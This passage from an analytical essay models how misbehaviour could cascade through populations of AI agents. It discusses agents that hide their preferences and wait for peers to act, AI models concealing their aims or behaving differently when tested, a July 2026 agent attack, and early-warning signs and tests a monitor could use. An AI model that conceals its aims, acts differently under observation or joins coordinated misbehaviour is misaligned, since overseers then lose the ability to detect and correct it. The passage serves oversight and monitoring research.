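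The time available to react depends on how varied the thresholds are and how quickly agents see what others do. The first cascade takes 15 hours if agents check on each other once an hour, but only 15 minutes if they check every minute. If all 15 have a threshold of 1, they act together at the next check, with almost no warning. Making agents more visible to one another may help them coordinate and catch mistakes, but in this model it also speeds up the cascade. A monitor that sees each act as soon as the agents do could still stop the first few.

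This argument comes from a model whose main assumption is that agents have lasting preferences, hide them, and decide when to reveal them by watching other agents. That assumption is untested. In experiments, individual AI models have concealed their aims and behaved differently when they suspected a test, but that doesn't show that they wait for other agents to act first. The July 2026 attack isn't clear evidence either, because most of the agents whose reasons METR examined joined to get information or solutions, which an agent with no hidden wish to attack could also want.

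An operator could test for hidden thresholds directly by telling isolated agents that various numbers of their peers had misbehaved and recording how each agent responded. This would measure the agents' willingness to misbehave before any cascade began, provided they believed what they were told.

### Would there be early-warning signs?

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In simple contagion without immunity, if infections last five hours on average, a small outbreak takes about 7 hours to shrink by half at R = 0.5, 17 hours at R = 0.8 and 35 hours at R = 0.9. An operator who saw outbreaks lasting longer each month would have reason to worry, even if each one eventually ended.

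De Marzo and colleagues' model of conformity predicts a similar slowdown. In the earlier example, the group supports A but switches to B once there are about 28 committed supporters of B for every 100 ordinary agents. Suppose a few ordinary agents switch to B by chance. The last column shows how many rounds it takes for half of that change to disappear, where a round is one new answer per agent.

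| Committed agents per 100 ordinary ones | Ordinary agents supporting A | Rounds to recover halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 93% | 1.2 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.8 |
| 27 | 86% | 2.8 |

Recovery slows mostly near the tipping point. With 20 committed agents, the group is more than two-thirds of the way there, but recovery takes only about half a round longer than with none. In a group of 50, random changes of opinion could easily hide a difference that small.

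Slower recovery can also have an innocent cause, such as busy operators taking longer to reset infected sessions. And the sign appears only if the population approaches the threshold gradually. There is no warning when a rewritten message raises R from 0.6 to 1.2 in one step, or when a faulty shared file makes a fifth of the agents misbehave at once.

The method fails when thresholds are fixed, even if nothing changes suddenly. In the second population of the Kuran example, one misbehaving agent has no effect on the others, so the group appears to recover immediately every time an operator runs the test. If two agents misbehaved at the same time, all 15 would end up misbehaving.
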